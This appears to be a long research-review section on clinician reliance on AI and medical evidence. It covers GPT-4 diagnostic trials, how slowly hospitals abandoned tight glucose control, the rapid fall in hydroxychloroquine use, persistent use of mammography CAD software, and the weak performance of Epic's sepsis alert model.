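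### Doctors with AI and AI alone

In both the dermatology and the ultrasound studies, the AI alone did better than the people it advised. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result of this kind. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with either their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, or those resources plus ChatGPT running on GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, named the most likely one, and proposed next steps.

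Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave physicians with GPT-4 a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians apparently gained almost nothing from having access to GPT-4. When the researchers entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, using a prompt they had developed carefully beforehand, its answers scored 92%.

The same research group got a different result when it studied decisions about treatment and further testing. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases in which new information appeared step by step. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors who used it.

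A third trial used the original diagnostic cases and the same scoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to work with a physician, without retraining the model. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 physicians used this version in two groups. One group pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered alone first, then pasted in the case with their answer. The AI also produced a table showing where its analysis and the physician's agreed and differed, with comments on each diagnosis.

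Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who first answered without AI scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The score for the AI alone is 90% in the paper's abstract and 87% in its results section, but neither comparison shows a reliable difference between the AI and the doctors who worked with it.

| Study | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
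|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4, late 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| The GPT-4 assistance trial, patient care | GPT-4, 2023–24 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 with special instructions, 2024–25 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | Llama-4 Scout with cited texts | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Scores in different rows are not always comparable, because the tasks and marking schemes differ. Doctors with AI did not beat the AI alone in any row. But Bokov and colleagues report that, in meta-analyses published in 2026, clinicians made better diagnoses on average with language models than without them, although the effect varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

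Models have improved much since these trials. According to the medical reference service epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, on five basic cognitive tasks of medicine. If they are right, a doctor who overrules a current model will usually make the answer worse, at least on those tasks. The older trials cannot establish this, but they offer evidence on why doctors might not benefit from a model that is better than they are.

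### Was it distrust?

One explanation for the gap between 92% and 76% is that physicians saw good advice and did not believe it. Goh and colleagues did not test this. Every physician whose chat log survived had used GPT-4, but the final scores do not reveal whether a physician rejected a right answer or never obtained one. The dermatology study did record physicians rejecting advice, because the screen displayed CORA's answer to every question. Even there, the physicians may have been confident in their own answers rather than distrustful of CORA.

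Poor prompting would produce the same scores even if physicians did not distrust the chatbot, and Goh and colleagues favour this explanation. Their physicians received no training in using the chatbot and could ask it whatever they liked, while the researchers wrote the prompt that scored 92%. Physicians who used chatbots more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and the others scored no higher with it. This fits the prompting explanation, but the margins of error are so wide that the two groups may not have differed.

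Chat logs offer a more direct way to check prompting. *Physicians' case entry styles when using GPT-4 chatbots* (HealthManagement.org) describes an analysis of logs from two trials, one on diagnosis and one on patient care, that sorted physicians into four ways of entering a case. Only a minority of physicians reported difficulty writing queries that produced relevant answers. This is some evidence against poor prompting, but physicians who received an acceptable answer would not know that a different query could have produced a better one.

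The trial by Everett and colleagues is the strongest evidence that access to the advice mattered more than willingness to accept it. The physicians had to enter the whole case, so they saw a full analysis regardless of their prompting skill, and their scores came close to the AI's. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis, 14 of the 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the required text, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading it. Physicians who distrusted the AI would have been more likely to keep their answers.

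However, the trials were a year apart and differed in more than the instructions to the AI. Only 8% of the later participants were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. In the later trial, a researcher also demonstrated the procedure at the start of each session. The later physicians may have trusted AI more from the beginning, so distrust could still explain part of the lower scores in 2023. The AI's own median score on these cases barely changed, from 92% to 89.5%.

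Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer could have improved partly by thinking again. This cannot explain the whole benefit, because physicians who saw the AI's answer first had no earlier answer to reconsider and scored at least as well.

The patient care trial also suggests that doctors did not generally distrust GPT-4. It began within a day of the diagnostic trial, used the same model and drew on the same specialties, mainly internal medicine, yet its physicians matched the AI's score. Doctors who thought GPT-4 was useless would have ignored it in both trials. Doctors might have trusted it more for planning treatment than for diagnosis, but other differences between the trials could matter as much. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) mentions differences in the information available, the scoring and how physicians interacted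 with the model.

#### Anchoring on a first diagnosis

A physician who reads a case usually forms a diagnosis before consulting the chatbot, and may then give too little weight to anything that contradicts that diagnosis. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. It looks the same as distrust of the chatbot, since the physician keeps a wrong answer after seeing a right one. But an anchored physician would also resist a trusted colleague's advice, and would behave much the same after hearing that the chatbot had improved.

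In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who had already committed to an answer. The difference would arise if the second group anchored on their own diagnosis, but also if physicians are more likely to follow AI advice that comes first.

The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. When it received the physician's answer along with the case, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it worked first, despite instructions to disregard the physician's views. Physicians who answered first therefore received less independent advice. Some who kept a wrong diagnosis had probably just seen the AI repeat it, so they were not rejecting good advice.

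Seeing the AI's answer first worked better here because the AI was usually right. With a less reliable version, the same order could do more harm, since physicians would have no answer of their own to defend. Having physicians answer first offers some protection against an update that makes the AI worse, but also reduces the benefit of one that makes it better.

#### What the scores reward

The marking scheme may have widened the gap. Of the 19 points available for each diagnostic case, 15 were for naming three plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against each. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 points and the next steps another 2. A missing answer scored zero, the same as a wrong one. A difference of 16 percentage points equals about 3 of the 19 points, and a chatbot could gain that many without diagnosing any patient more accurately, by listing the evidence more completely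 than a doctor with an hour for six cases.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI improved physicians' decisions as well as their thoroughness. A second opinion from the AI raised their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps by 15 percentage points, roughly double the improvement in the overall score. These decisions improved in 52 cases but got worse in 12, which shows that advice can help on average and still make some decisions worse.

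In the patient care trial, longer answers tended to score higher, and wrong statements did not lower the score. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 percentage points to 3.7. This adjustment may go too far if the extra length contained useful ideas, but the smaller figure is a safer guide to how much better the decisions were. A separate assessment of possible harm found little difference between the groups, and about 8% of answers in each carried a risk of severe harm.

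#### Cases that suit the model

Written cases also favour a chatbot because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the important facts and written them down in order. Goh and colleagues used cases that had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers, but models learn from many texts in this format. GPT-4's score of 92% also came from only three attempts at each of six cases. It scored 16 points higher than physicians without AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 30 points.

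A doctor who discounts the chatbot's advice could therefore be under-relying on it in the trial, even if the same caution would be reasonable in the clinic. At work, the doctor would type a short summary between appointments and might leave out the decisive symptom. The AI's reliability on such summaries could be well below 92%, so treating its diagnosis as a suggestion might be appropriate. Nearly all the trials supply a complete case, so they can't be used to check this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is an exception. Its physicians received spoken suggestions while still questioning a simulated patient, and they too showed signs of over-reliance.

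Distrust is therefore a weak explanation for the 16-point gap. The prompting and the marking scheme can each account for much of it, and physicians accepted plenty of advice when a trial showed them a full analysis. The dermatology and ultrasound studies are better evidence of under-reliance, because participants saw every answer and still failed to use much of the good advice. Researchers could separate distrust from anchoring by showing physicians identical answers with different labels, such as an old model, a new model or a senior colleague, and asking for their own diagnosis first in only half of the cases. If acceptance depended on the label, the physicians' opinion of the source would be influencing them, whereas if it depended only on whether they had already answered, the cause would be anchoring.

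### Reliability that stays fixed

None of these experiments can identify lingering distrust, because none recorded how reliable the participants had found earlier versions. Goh and colleagues asked physicians how often they had used chatbots, and more than half used them less than once a month. The physicians might have made little use of GPT-4 because they had bad experiences with an older model, or because they had hardly any experience with chatbots.

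The sessions also gave physicians little opportunity to adjust. Each session used a single version of a model throughout. The dermatology physicians saw 16 answers and never learned which were right. Even with immediate feedback, someone with the learning rate of 0.03 found in the ship experiments would have closed only about 17% of the gap between their opinion and the AI's true reliability after six cases, and 39% after 16. A low score for relative AI reliance in such a session therefore can't distinguish a doctor who would trust the tool appropriately within a month from one who never would.

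The two diagnostic trials that used the same six cases are the closest to a measurement over time. Physicians gained 2 points with GPT-4 in the first trial and 7 or 10 in the later one. But the AI's own score stayed about the same while the way physicians used it changed, so the larger gain doesn't show how fast doctors respond to a better model. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians through at least one version change and keep everything else about the tool the same.

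## How fast hospitals take up and give up treatments

Hospital records show what doctors did before and after the evidence about a treatment changed direction, so they can reveal how clinicians adjust over months or years, which a one-day experiment cannot. The speed of the response varied widely. American hospitals abandoned one drug within weeks, yet barely cut back on another treatment in the nearly four years after a large trial found it harmful.

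### Adoption, de-adoption and medical reversal

*Adoption* means taking up a new practice, and *de-adoption* means giving up a practice or tool after evidence shows that it is useless or harmful. The usual reason for de-adoption is a *medical reversal*, in which better research contradicts a practice already in use. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reviews 109 publications and finds 43 terms for de-adoption. It distinguishes reversal from replacement, in which doctors move from a treatment that works to one that works better.

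Reversals are common among the practices that researchers retest. Of 1,344 articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010, 363 re-examined an established practice, and 146 of those (40%) contradicted it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals. *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine* (Niven, 2015) found that later research had reversed 49% of the intensive care findings that anyone had tried to replicate. Researchers probably prefer to retest practices they already doubt, which would make these percentages higher than the share of all medical practices that are wrong.

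Doctors usually respond to a reversal to some extent. In the review by Niven and colleagues, use of a practice fell in all 13 studies where somebody took active steps to end it, such as withdrawing a drug or training staff. It also fell in 23 of the 26 studies where nobody took such steps. But these counts include small falls as well as complete abandonment, and researchers may be more likely to write up a practice that changed. Niven describes waiting for published research to spread as the most common and least successful approach to de-adoption.

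### Tight control of blood sugar

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, which doctors can lower with insulin. In November 2001, researchers in Leuven, Belgium, reported that *tight control*, keeping blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, reduced deaths among surgical patients in intensive care. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* notes that the setting was unusual because two-thirds of the patients were recovering from heart or chest surgery, and each had their own nurse, whereas most American units had one nurse for two patients. Tight control nevertheless became standard for all intensive care patients, and quality programmes added it to their lists of recommended care.

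The Leuven researchers could not repeat the result in their own medical patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In 2009, an international trial called NICE-SUGAR compared tight control with a looser target in 6,104 patients. More patients died under tight control, and more had dangerously low blood sugar (*hypoglycaemia*).

Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, measured how American practice responded to the Leuven trial and to NICE-SUGAR. They studied 353,464 patients admitted to 113 intensive care units between 2001 and 2012, using *interrupted time-series analysis*. This method estimates the trend before an event, extends it to predict what would have happened without the event, and compares the prediction with what did happen. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the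 evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation:

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*T* + *β*₂*X* + *β*₃*TX*

*Y* is the outcome, *X* is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and *T* is the number of quarters since the event (negative before it). *β*₁ is the slope of the earlier trend, *β*₂ is any immediate jump, and *β*₃ is any change in slope. If doctors all stopped a practice overnight, the change would appear in *β*₂, while a gradual decline would appear in *β*₃. Slow background changes have little effect on the estimates because they are part of the trend, but another event at about the same time can produce a misleading jump. Researchers can guard against this by adding a comparison group that the event did not affect.

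The table shows the main results. Its figures for the end of 2012 come from Bejaimal's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence-based literature*.

| Patients with | Before the Leuven trial | Relative change per quarter after it | Immediate relative change after NICE-SUGAR | End of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight control | 17.2% | +1.7% | None | 27.5% |
| Hypoglycaemia | 3.0% | +2.5% | −22.4% | 5.2% |
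| High blood sugar | 40.2% | −0.6% | None | 33.0% |

Tight control started at 17.2% of patients and rose by a relative 1.7% each quarter, which added about 0.3 percentage points in the first quarter. Compounded over the 29 quarters between the two trials, that rise brings tight control to about 28%. Adoption was therefore slow too, with about 11 more patients in every 100 receiving tight control after more than seven years.

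That rise stopped after NICE-SUGAR but did not reverse. At the earlier pace, tight control would have reached about 36% of patients by the end of 2012. This projection is uncertain because adoption often levels off anyway, but the trial may have prevented some new adoption even though it led to little de-adoption.

Hypoglycaemia fell at once, perhaps because doctors could see it on a blood test. No single unit could have noticed the extra deaths. If a treatment raised the death rate from 25% to 27.5%, a unit would need nearly 4,900 patients with the treatment and as many without it to detect the difference, by the sample-size formula used earlier to compare two AI versions. A unit with 600 admissions a year would take about 16 years to admit that many.

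#### What first-day readings can show

Niven and colleagues classified patients by their most extreme blood sugar reading on the first day in intensive care, not by whether they received insulin. Some patients are within the target range without treatment, which probably explains much of the 17.2% who were in range before the Leuven trial. If that share stayed constant, the new practice accounts for only about 10 percentage points of the 27.5% in range in 2012, and the figure would have fallen only to about 17% even if hospitals had completely abandoned the practice. The measure also misses any change in treatment after the first day.

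*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* (Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of more than 8,000 patients in which average glucose on the first day was a good guide to control throughout the stay. That supports using first-day averages, but not necessarily the most extreme reading. The American study also had no comparison group, as Bejaimal notes. The finding of little de-adoption is probably right, but the exact amount is uncertain.

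Later evidence suggests that the slow response was less deadly than it first seemed, though still a mistake. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled data on 14,171 patients from 20 trials. The death rate was 27.3% with tight control and 26.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But severe hypoglycaemia was more than three times as common with tight control, and no group of patients clearly benefited.

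### Responses in other countries

Kaukonen and colleagues studied 176,505 patients in 49 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand, covering two years before NICE-SUGAR and two years after. Judging by first-day readings, none of the units practised tight blood sugar control in either period, so they had none to give up. Average blood sugar rose from about 143 to 145 milligrams per decilitre after the trial, too small a change to matter to patients.

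The increase was slightly larger in the nine units that had taken part in NICE-SUGAR, and Kaukonen and colleagues suggest that taking part in research could help units act on the results. The evidence for this is weak, because four of the nine slightly tightened their glucose control, and moderate hypoglycaemia fell only in the units that had not taken part. The review by Niven and colleagues also includes a study of high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer, in which hospitals that had joined clinical trials gave up the treatment no faster than others.

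Moderate hypoglycaemia fell by a relative 14% across all 49 units, even though they had not been using tight glucose control. Some of the 22% drop in the United States may therefore have had causes other than doctors' response to NICE-SUGAR.

Hospitals' own accounts of their practice were unreliable. In an earlier survey that Kaukonen and colleagues cite, 41% of Australian and New Zealand units reported using tight blood sugar control for at least some patients. In Germany, 65% of units believed they used it in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but only 6% of those patients had blood sugar in the tight range. Surveys that ask hospitals for their policy on checking AI advice could mislead in the same way.

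Seven Dutch intensive care units loosened their control of blood sugar. *Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015) reports that average blood sugar rose between 2008 and 2014 and that low readings became less common. Practice changed after the NICE-SUGAR trial and after new international guidelines in 2012, but it changed more often after local guidelines were revised. The new local guidelines may have caused these changes, or doctors may have written down what they had already decided to do.

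Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital group, also moved away from tight blood sugar control. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,150 admissions for septic shock there between 2005 and 2013. Average blood sugar rose gradually from about 103 to 137 milligrams per decilitre, from inside the tight range to well above it. Steroid use also fell after an unfavourable trial.

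The same hospitals stopped using the sepsis drug Xigris altogether when a new trial contradicted the original evidence and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Rowan, Welch and colleagues (2008) report in *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)* that Xigris reduced deaths within 28 days by 6.1 percentage points in the original trial, published in 2001. According to *The Emperor Has No Clothes?*, later trials in children and lower-risk adults had already failed to show a benefit. Because the new trial and the withdrawal came together, nobody can tell how many doctors would have stopped on the evidence alone.

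### Rapid changes during the pandemic

In the first months of COVID-19, doctors responded to evidence within days or weeks. La, Fillmore and colleagues studied American veterans' hospitals in *Factors associated with the speed and scope of diffusion of COVID-19 therapeutics* (2022). In the last week of March 2020, 81.5% of intensive care patients with COVID-19 received hydroxychloroquine, an old drug for lupus and arthritis. By mid-May only 3.9% did, so use had halved about every week and a half. Use began to fall right after researchers posted a paper, not yet peer-reviewed, suggesting that high doses of a related drug were harmful.

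Bradley, Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry*, found the same pattern at 85 American hospitals. Hydroxychloroquine use fell from 55.2% of patients in March and April to 4.8% in May and June, then to 0.8% in July and August. They suggest that doctors gave the drug up easily because prescribing it had not become an ingrained habit and no national programme supported it.

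Good news also spread quickly. Doctors in the veterans' hospitals began prescribing more of the steroid dexamethasone on the day that a press release announced its benefits, and use was close to its peak the next day. But how widely doctors used a drug did not simply follow the strength of the evidence:

| Drug | Evidence | Highest use in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Laboratory data at first, later trials showed no benefit | 81.5% |
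| Dexamethasone | First drug shown to reduce deaths | 96.0% |
| Tocilizumab | Conflicting trials | 48.0% |
| Baricitinib | Consistently favourable trials, but later | 31.5% |

La and colleagues conclude that the first effective drug of its kind has a lasting advantage. Baricitinib had better evidence than dexamethasone and eventually proved safer, but it arrived when doctors already had a treatment. Doctors also did not reduce their use of the antiviral remdesivir when later studies found no benefit. A better AI tool could face the same difficulty if doctors are content with the one they have.

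### What speeds up abandonment and what slows it

Seeing a patient harmed can change a doctor's behaviour. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) studied doctors who treated patients with an irregular heartbeat. Warfarin reduces these patients' risk of stroke but can cause serious bleeding. After one of a doctor's patients bled while taking warfarin, the odds that the doctor prescribed it to later patients were 21% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance of prescribing it to 44%. The margin of error runs from a 38% reduction to no effect, so the result is borderline. After a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, doctors did not significantly change their prescribing.

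The effect of a bleed was larger for patients the doctor treated later, whereas under the delta rule it should have faded as the doctor saw more patients. The study may therefore show something like lingering distrust, although the drug's risks had not changed.

Doctors may also be afraid to stop a treatment. In The Incidental Economist's *This is why we can’t have nice things*, the physician Aaron Carroll explains that tight control feels like caring for patients, while returning to ordinary monitoring feels like ignoring them. *International survey of De-implementation of initiating parenteral nutrition early* (van Puffelen, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) found similar fears in children's intensive care. A large trial had shown that children did better if doctors waited a week before feeding them through a vein. About a year later, only 65% of the 81 units that answered the survey knew of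 the result. Of the 43 units whose respondent had read the trial paper, five had completely stopped early intravenous feeding because of it, and 16 had changed nothing.

Of the 33 units that had not fully stopped early feeding, 17 doubted that waiting was safe for undernourished children and 11 doubted that it was safe for newborns. Yet the trial had reported that early feeding did more harm to newborns and to children at the highest risk of malnutrition. Eleven units were waiting for updates to international guidelines, which had not been revised for 8 to 13 years. Guidelines can therefore delay de-adoption until someone revises them, and speed it up afterwards.

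Taking a drug off the market changes prescribing more reliably than warning doctors about it. Niven and colleagues describe in their review how American doctors kept prescribing the stomach drug cisapride despite the regulator's strongest warning. Prescribing of the diet drug fenfluramine also stayed the same despite reports of harm, and changed only when the drug left the market.

Doctors sometimes have good reasons for not following a trial. Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical implementation gap*, tracked the effects of six surgical trials in England. Practice moved in line with three of them, although one change took a decade and another began before the results were out. For the other three, interviewees cited evidence from other sources as a reason for not following the trial. For varicose veins, a newer trial had superseded the results. Doctors could make the same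 argument for ignoring a study of an old AI version, and they would often be right.

These cases make it hard to give one typical delay. The common estimate that research takes 17 years to reach practice rests on old trials. *Does It Really Take 17 Years* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan to re-examine it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A treatment's effect usually stays much the same while doctors learn more about it, whereas an AI tool can itself improve or deteriorate. When a trial reverses earlier findings about a treatment, the treatment most likely never worked as well as people thought.

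A treatment's effects can also vary. *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (2023) raises the possibility that trials of tight control had different results partly because hospitals differed in how early they fed patients through a vein. An AI's reliability similarly depends on the cases and on how doctors use it, but it can also change overnight, with no change in the hospital, if the developer replaces the model.

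Old evidence is therefore much less useful for AI. Adigbli and colleagues could usefully pool 20 trials because the trials all tested much the same treatment, but an average across 20 versions of a chatbot might not describe any of them. Medicine's usual advice on adoption also needs changing. The American College of Physicians' *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) quotes a commentary that recommends phasing in new practices gradually and waiting for confirmation where possible. Hospitals could still phase in a new AI version gradually, but the version may be gone before several good studies of it appear.

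A hospital that stops using an unreliable AI tool should plan to test a later version, whereas it has little reason to retry a harmful treatment the next year. The closest parallel is tocilizumab. Doctors in the veterans' hospitals used it much less after discouraging trial results in 2020, then returned to it after trials in early 2021 found that it helped when combined with newer standard treatments. This shows that doctors can reconsider within months, at least when prominent new evidence gives them a reason.

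When the manufacturer withdrew Xigris, doctors could no longer prescribe it. A developer who withdraws a faulty AI model usually replaces it with another. Doctors lose the faulty version immediately, but may keep their habit of following the software's advice unchecked. Developers also don't always withdraw tools that don't help, and radiologists went on using ineffective mammography software for years.

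Distrust can spread from one product to similar ones. After the manufacturer of the painkiller rofecoxib withdrew it for safety reasons, doctors in several countries also prescribed other drugs of the same class less often. Doctors who have a bad experience with one chatbot might avoid others too, much as people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues carried their opinions from one task to the next. Avoiding similar products is reasonable if they share the same flaw, but a new version may have fixed it.

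The warfarin study suggests that distrust of AI could be especially persistent. A doctor who harms a patient by following bad advice will probably remember it, but one who misses a diagnosis without consulting a chatbot may never learn that the chatbot would have caught it. This is an extrapolation from one drug, but it fits the hot stove effect, in which people who avoid an option never see that it has improved.

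The timings apply least well to AI. Doctors dropped hydroxychloroquine in weeks but kept tight control for years, so neither case predicts how quickly they will respond to an AI update. Local rules probably will influence how doctors use AI, as they did with treatments. If a hospital requires doctors to check every answer because an early version was weak, the rule could remain for years after the AI improves. A rule that lets doctors skip checks because one version tested well could also remain after that version is replaced. To avoid both problems, the hospital could name the tested version in the rule and have the rule expire when the developer replaces that version.

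## How clinicians responded to mammography software and sepsis alerts

American radiologists kept using one kind of mammography software for years after studies found it did not help them. Staff at some hospitals ignored most of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model. Records of routine use are weak evidence of why clinicians acted as they did, since a facility can run software that its radiologists ignore, and a nurse can dismiss an alert for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

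### Mammography software that stayed in use

Computer-aided detection software marks spots on a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether they matter. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) reports that the software then spread rapidly and came to cost over $400 million a year, despite little evidence that it made radiologists more accurate.

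The same study compared 495,818 examinations that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, all between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared between 91% and 92% of healthy women either way, and screening detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups.

Of the radiologists, 107 had worked both with and without the software. Their odds of finding a cancer were 47% lower with it, which would reduce a sensitivity of 87% to about 78%. The confidence interval ran from a 71% reduction to a 3% reduction, and the examinations were not randomised, so the true harm may have been small. But a large benefit would probably have shown up in 625,625 examinations.

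Researchers had been publishing unfavourable results about mammography software since 2007, and John Keen and colleagues expected its use to fall. They drew random samples of 400 American mammography facilities in each of three years. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) reports that 91.4% of digital facilities used the software in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to 5 percentage points between 2008 and 2016, but not for widespread abandonment. The 2015 study probably came out too late to affect the last survey much, so the results mainly show how facilities responded to the earlier papers.

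Although the percentage held steady, many of the installations were new. The number of digital facilities surveyed rose from 140 in the first survey to 388 in the last, as American radiology moved from film to digital images. Most facilities that went digital during those years therefore had the software too, and many of them probably installed it after the first unfavourable papers appeared. Some were thus taking up a practice that had already been discredited, unlike the intensive care units that simply continued tight blood sugar control after 2009.

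### Trust, payment, workflow and fear of lawsuits

Radiologists may have kept the software because they believed in it. Keen and colleagues, as reported by Radiology Business, suggest that radiologists think the software helps them find microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, and that they may not know about or accept the unfavourable studies. They also suggest that radiologists disagree about the value of finding *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. Some studies found that the software detected more of these cases but fewer invasive cancers, so two radiologists could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the software was useful.

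Payment could have kept the software in use even if no radiologist trusted it, because a facility that switched it off would lose the extra fee. The software's rapid spread after 2002 fits this explanation, but it would also fit real enthusiasm. Workflow could have had the same effect, because once software runs automatically on every mammogram, removing it takes more effort than ignoring its marks.

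Fear of lawsuits could make radiologists want to keep the software or to stop using it. They might worry about missing a cancer that the software would have marked. But a radiologist who overrules a mark that turns out to be cancer may be in a worse legal position than one who never saw the mark. The surveys did not measure this fear or how much money facilities made from the software, so we cannot determine from them how much each contributed.

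If radiologists had followed many of the software's false marks, they would have recalled more healthy women. In the 2015 study they did not, which would make sense if they dismissed most of the marks. The lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists suggests that they relied on the software in a different way, by searching less carefully where it had marked nothing. The British breast-screening readers described earlier were also less likely to find a cancer when the AI had missed it.

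A change in payment would better test whether trust explains use of the software. An insurer might stop paying extra for it while the evidence about its accuracy stayed the same. If facilities then quickly dropped the software, money would be a better explanation than trust. If use did not change, researchers would still have to separate trust from habit and legal worries.

### A newer system with better evidence

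Newer mammography AI has done much better in a large trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Under standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

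The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial aimed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly succeeded, since the margin of error extended to a rate 18% higher. Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

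The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* adds that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If that figure refers to the number of readings, the average fell from two per mammogram to about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one reader. The radiologists therefore relied heavily on the software to identify women at low risk. That reliance was not premature for the system in the trial, because the researchers compared the whole arrangement, including the use of a single reader for most mammograms, with double reading.

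MASAI's rules determined how radiologists used the new AI, so the trial cannot show whether the old software's poor record made them reluctant to accept it. Radiologists who had spent years dismissing false marks might reasonably distrust any successor at first. To test this, researchers could give the same new AI to radiologists with and without experience of the old software and compare how often each group acted on the AI's marks. Hospitals that replaced their sepsis alerts provide more direct evidence on the effect of a poor predecessor.

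### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis can kill quickly, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Epic, whose software manages patient records at many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to help hospitals identify sepsis early. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chose.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had checked it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an *area under the curve* of 0.63. This means the model had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67%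 of sepsis cases even though it sent alerts for 18% of hospitalisations.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore partly learned to predict what clinicians already suspected. In Michigan's test, only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

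Epic disputed the study, arguing that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). That is a reasonable objection to the 12% figure, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. Clinicians were also finding many cases without the model, since 60% of the patients it missed still received timely antibiotics. However, Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that UCHealth in Colorado had 19% fewer alerts with Epic's model than with a simpler warning score.

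A November 2025 comparison of two county hospitals found that only 8.1% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts were correct and that patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) had examined the model at the same hospitals and found a median warning time of zero minutes, which means at least half of the correct alerts gave no advance warning.

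Ignoring such alerts can be reasonable. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to evaluate a patient. If 8.1% of alerts are correct, staff spend about 123 minutes on alerts for each case of sepsis they find. If half of the correct alerts come too late to matter, staff spend nearly 250 minutes for each useful one. Saving a life is worth much more than four hours of work, but not every early alert saves a life, and staff would have spent some of that time on other seriously ill patients.

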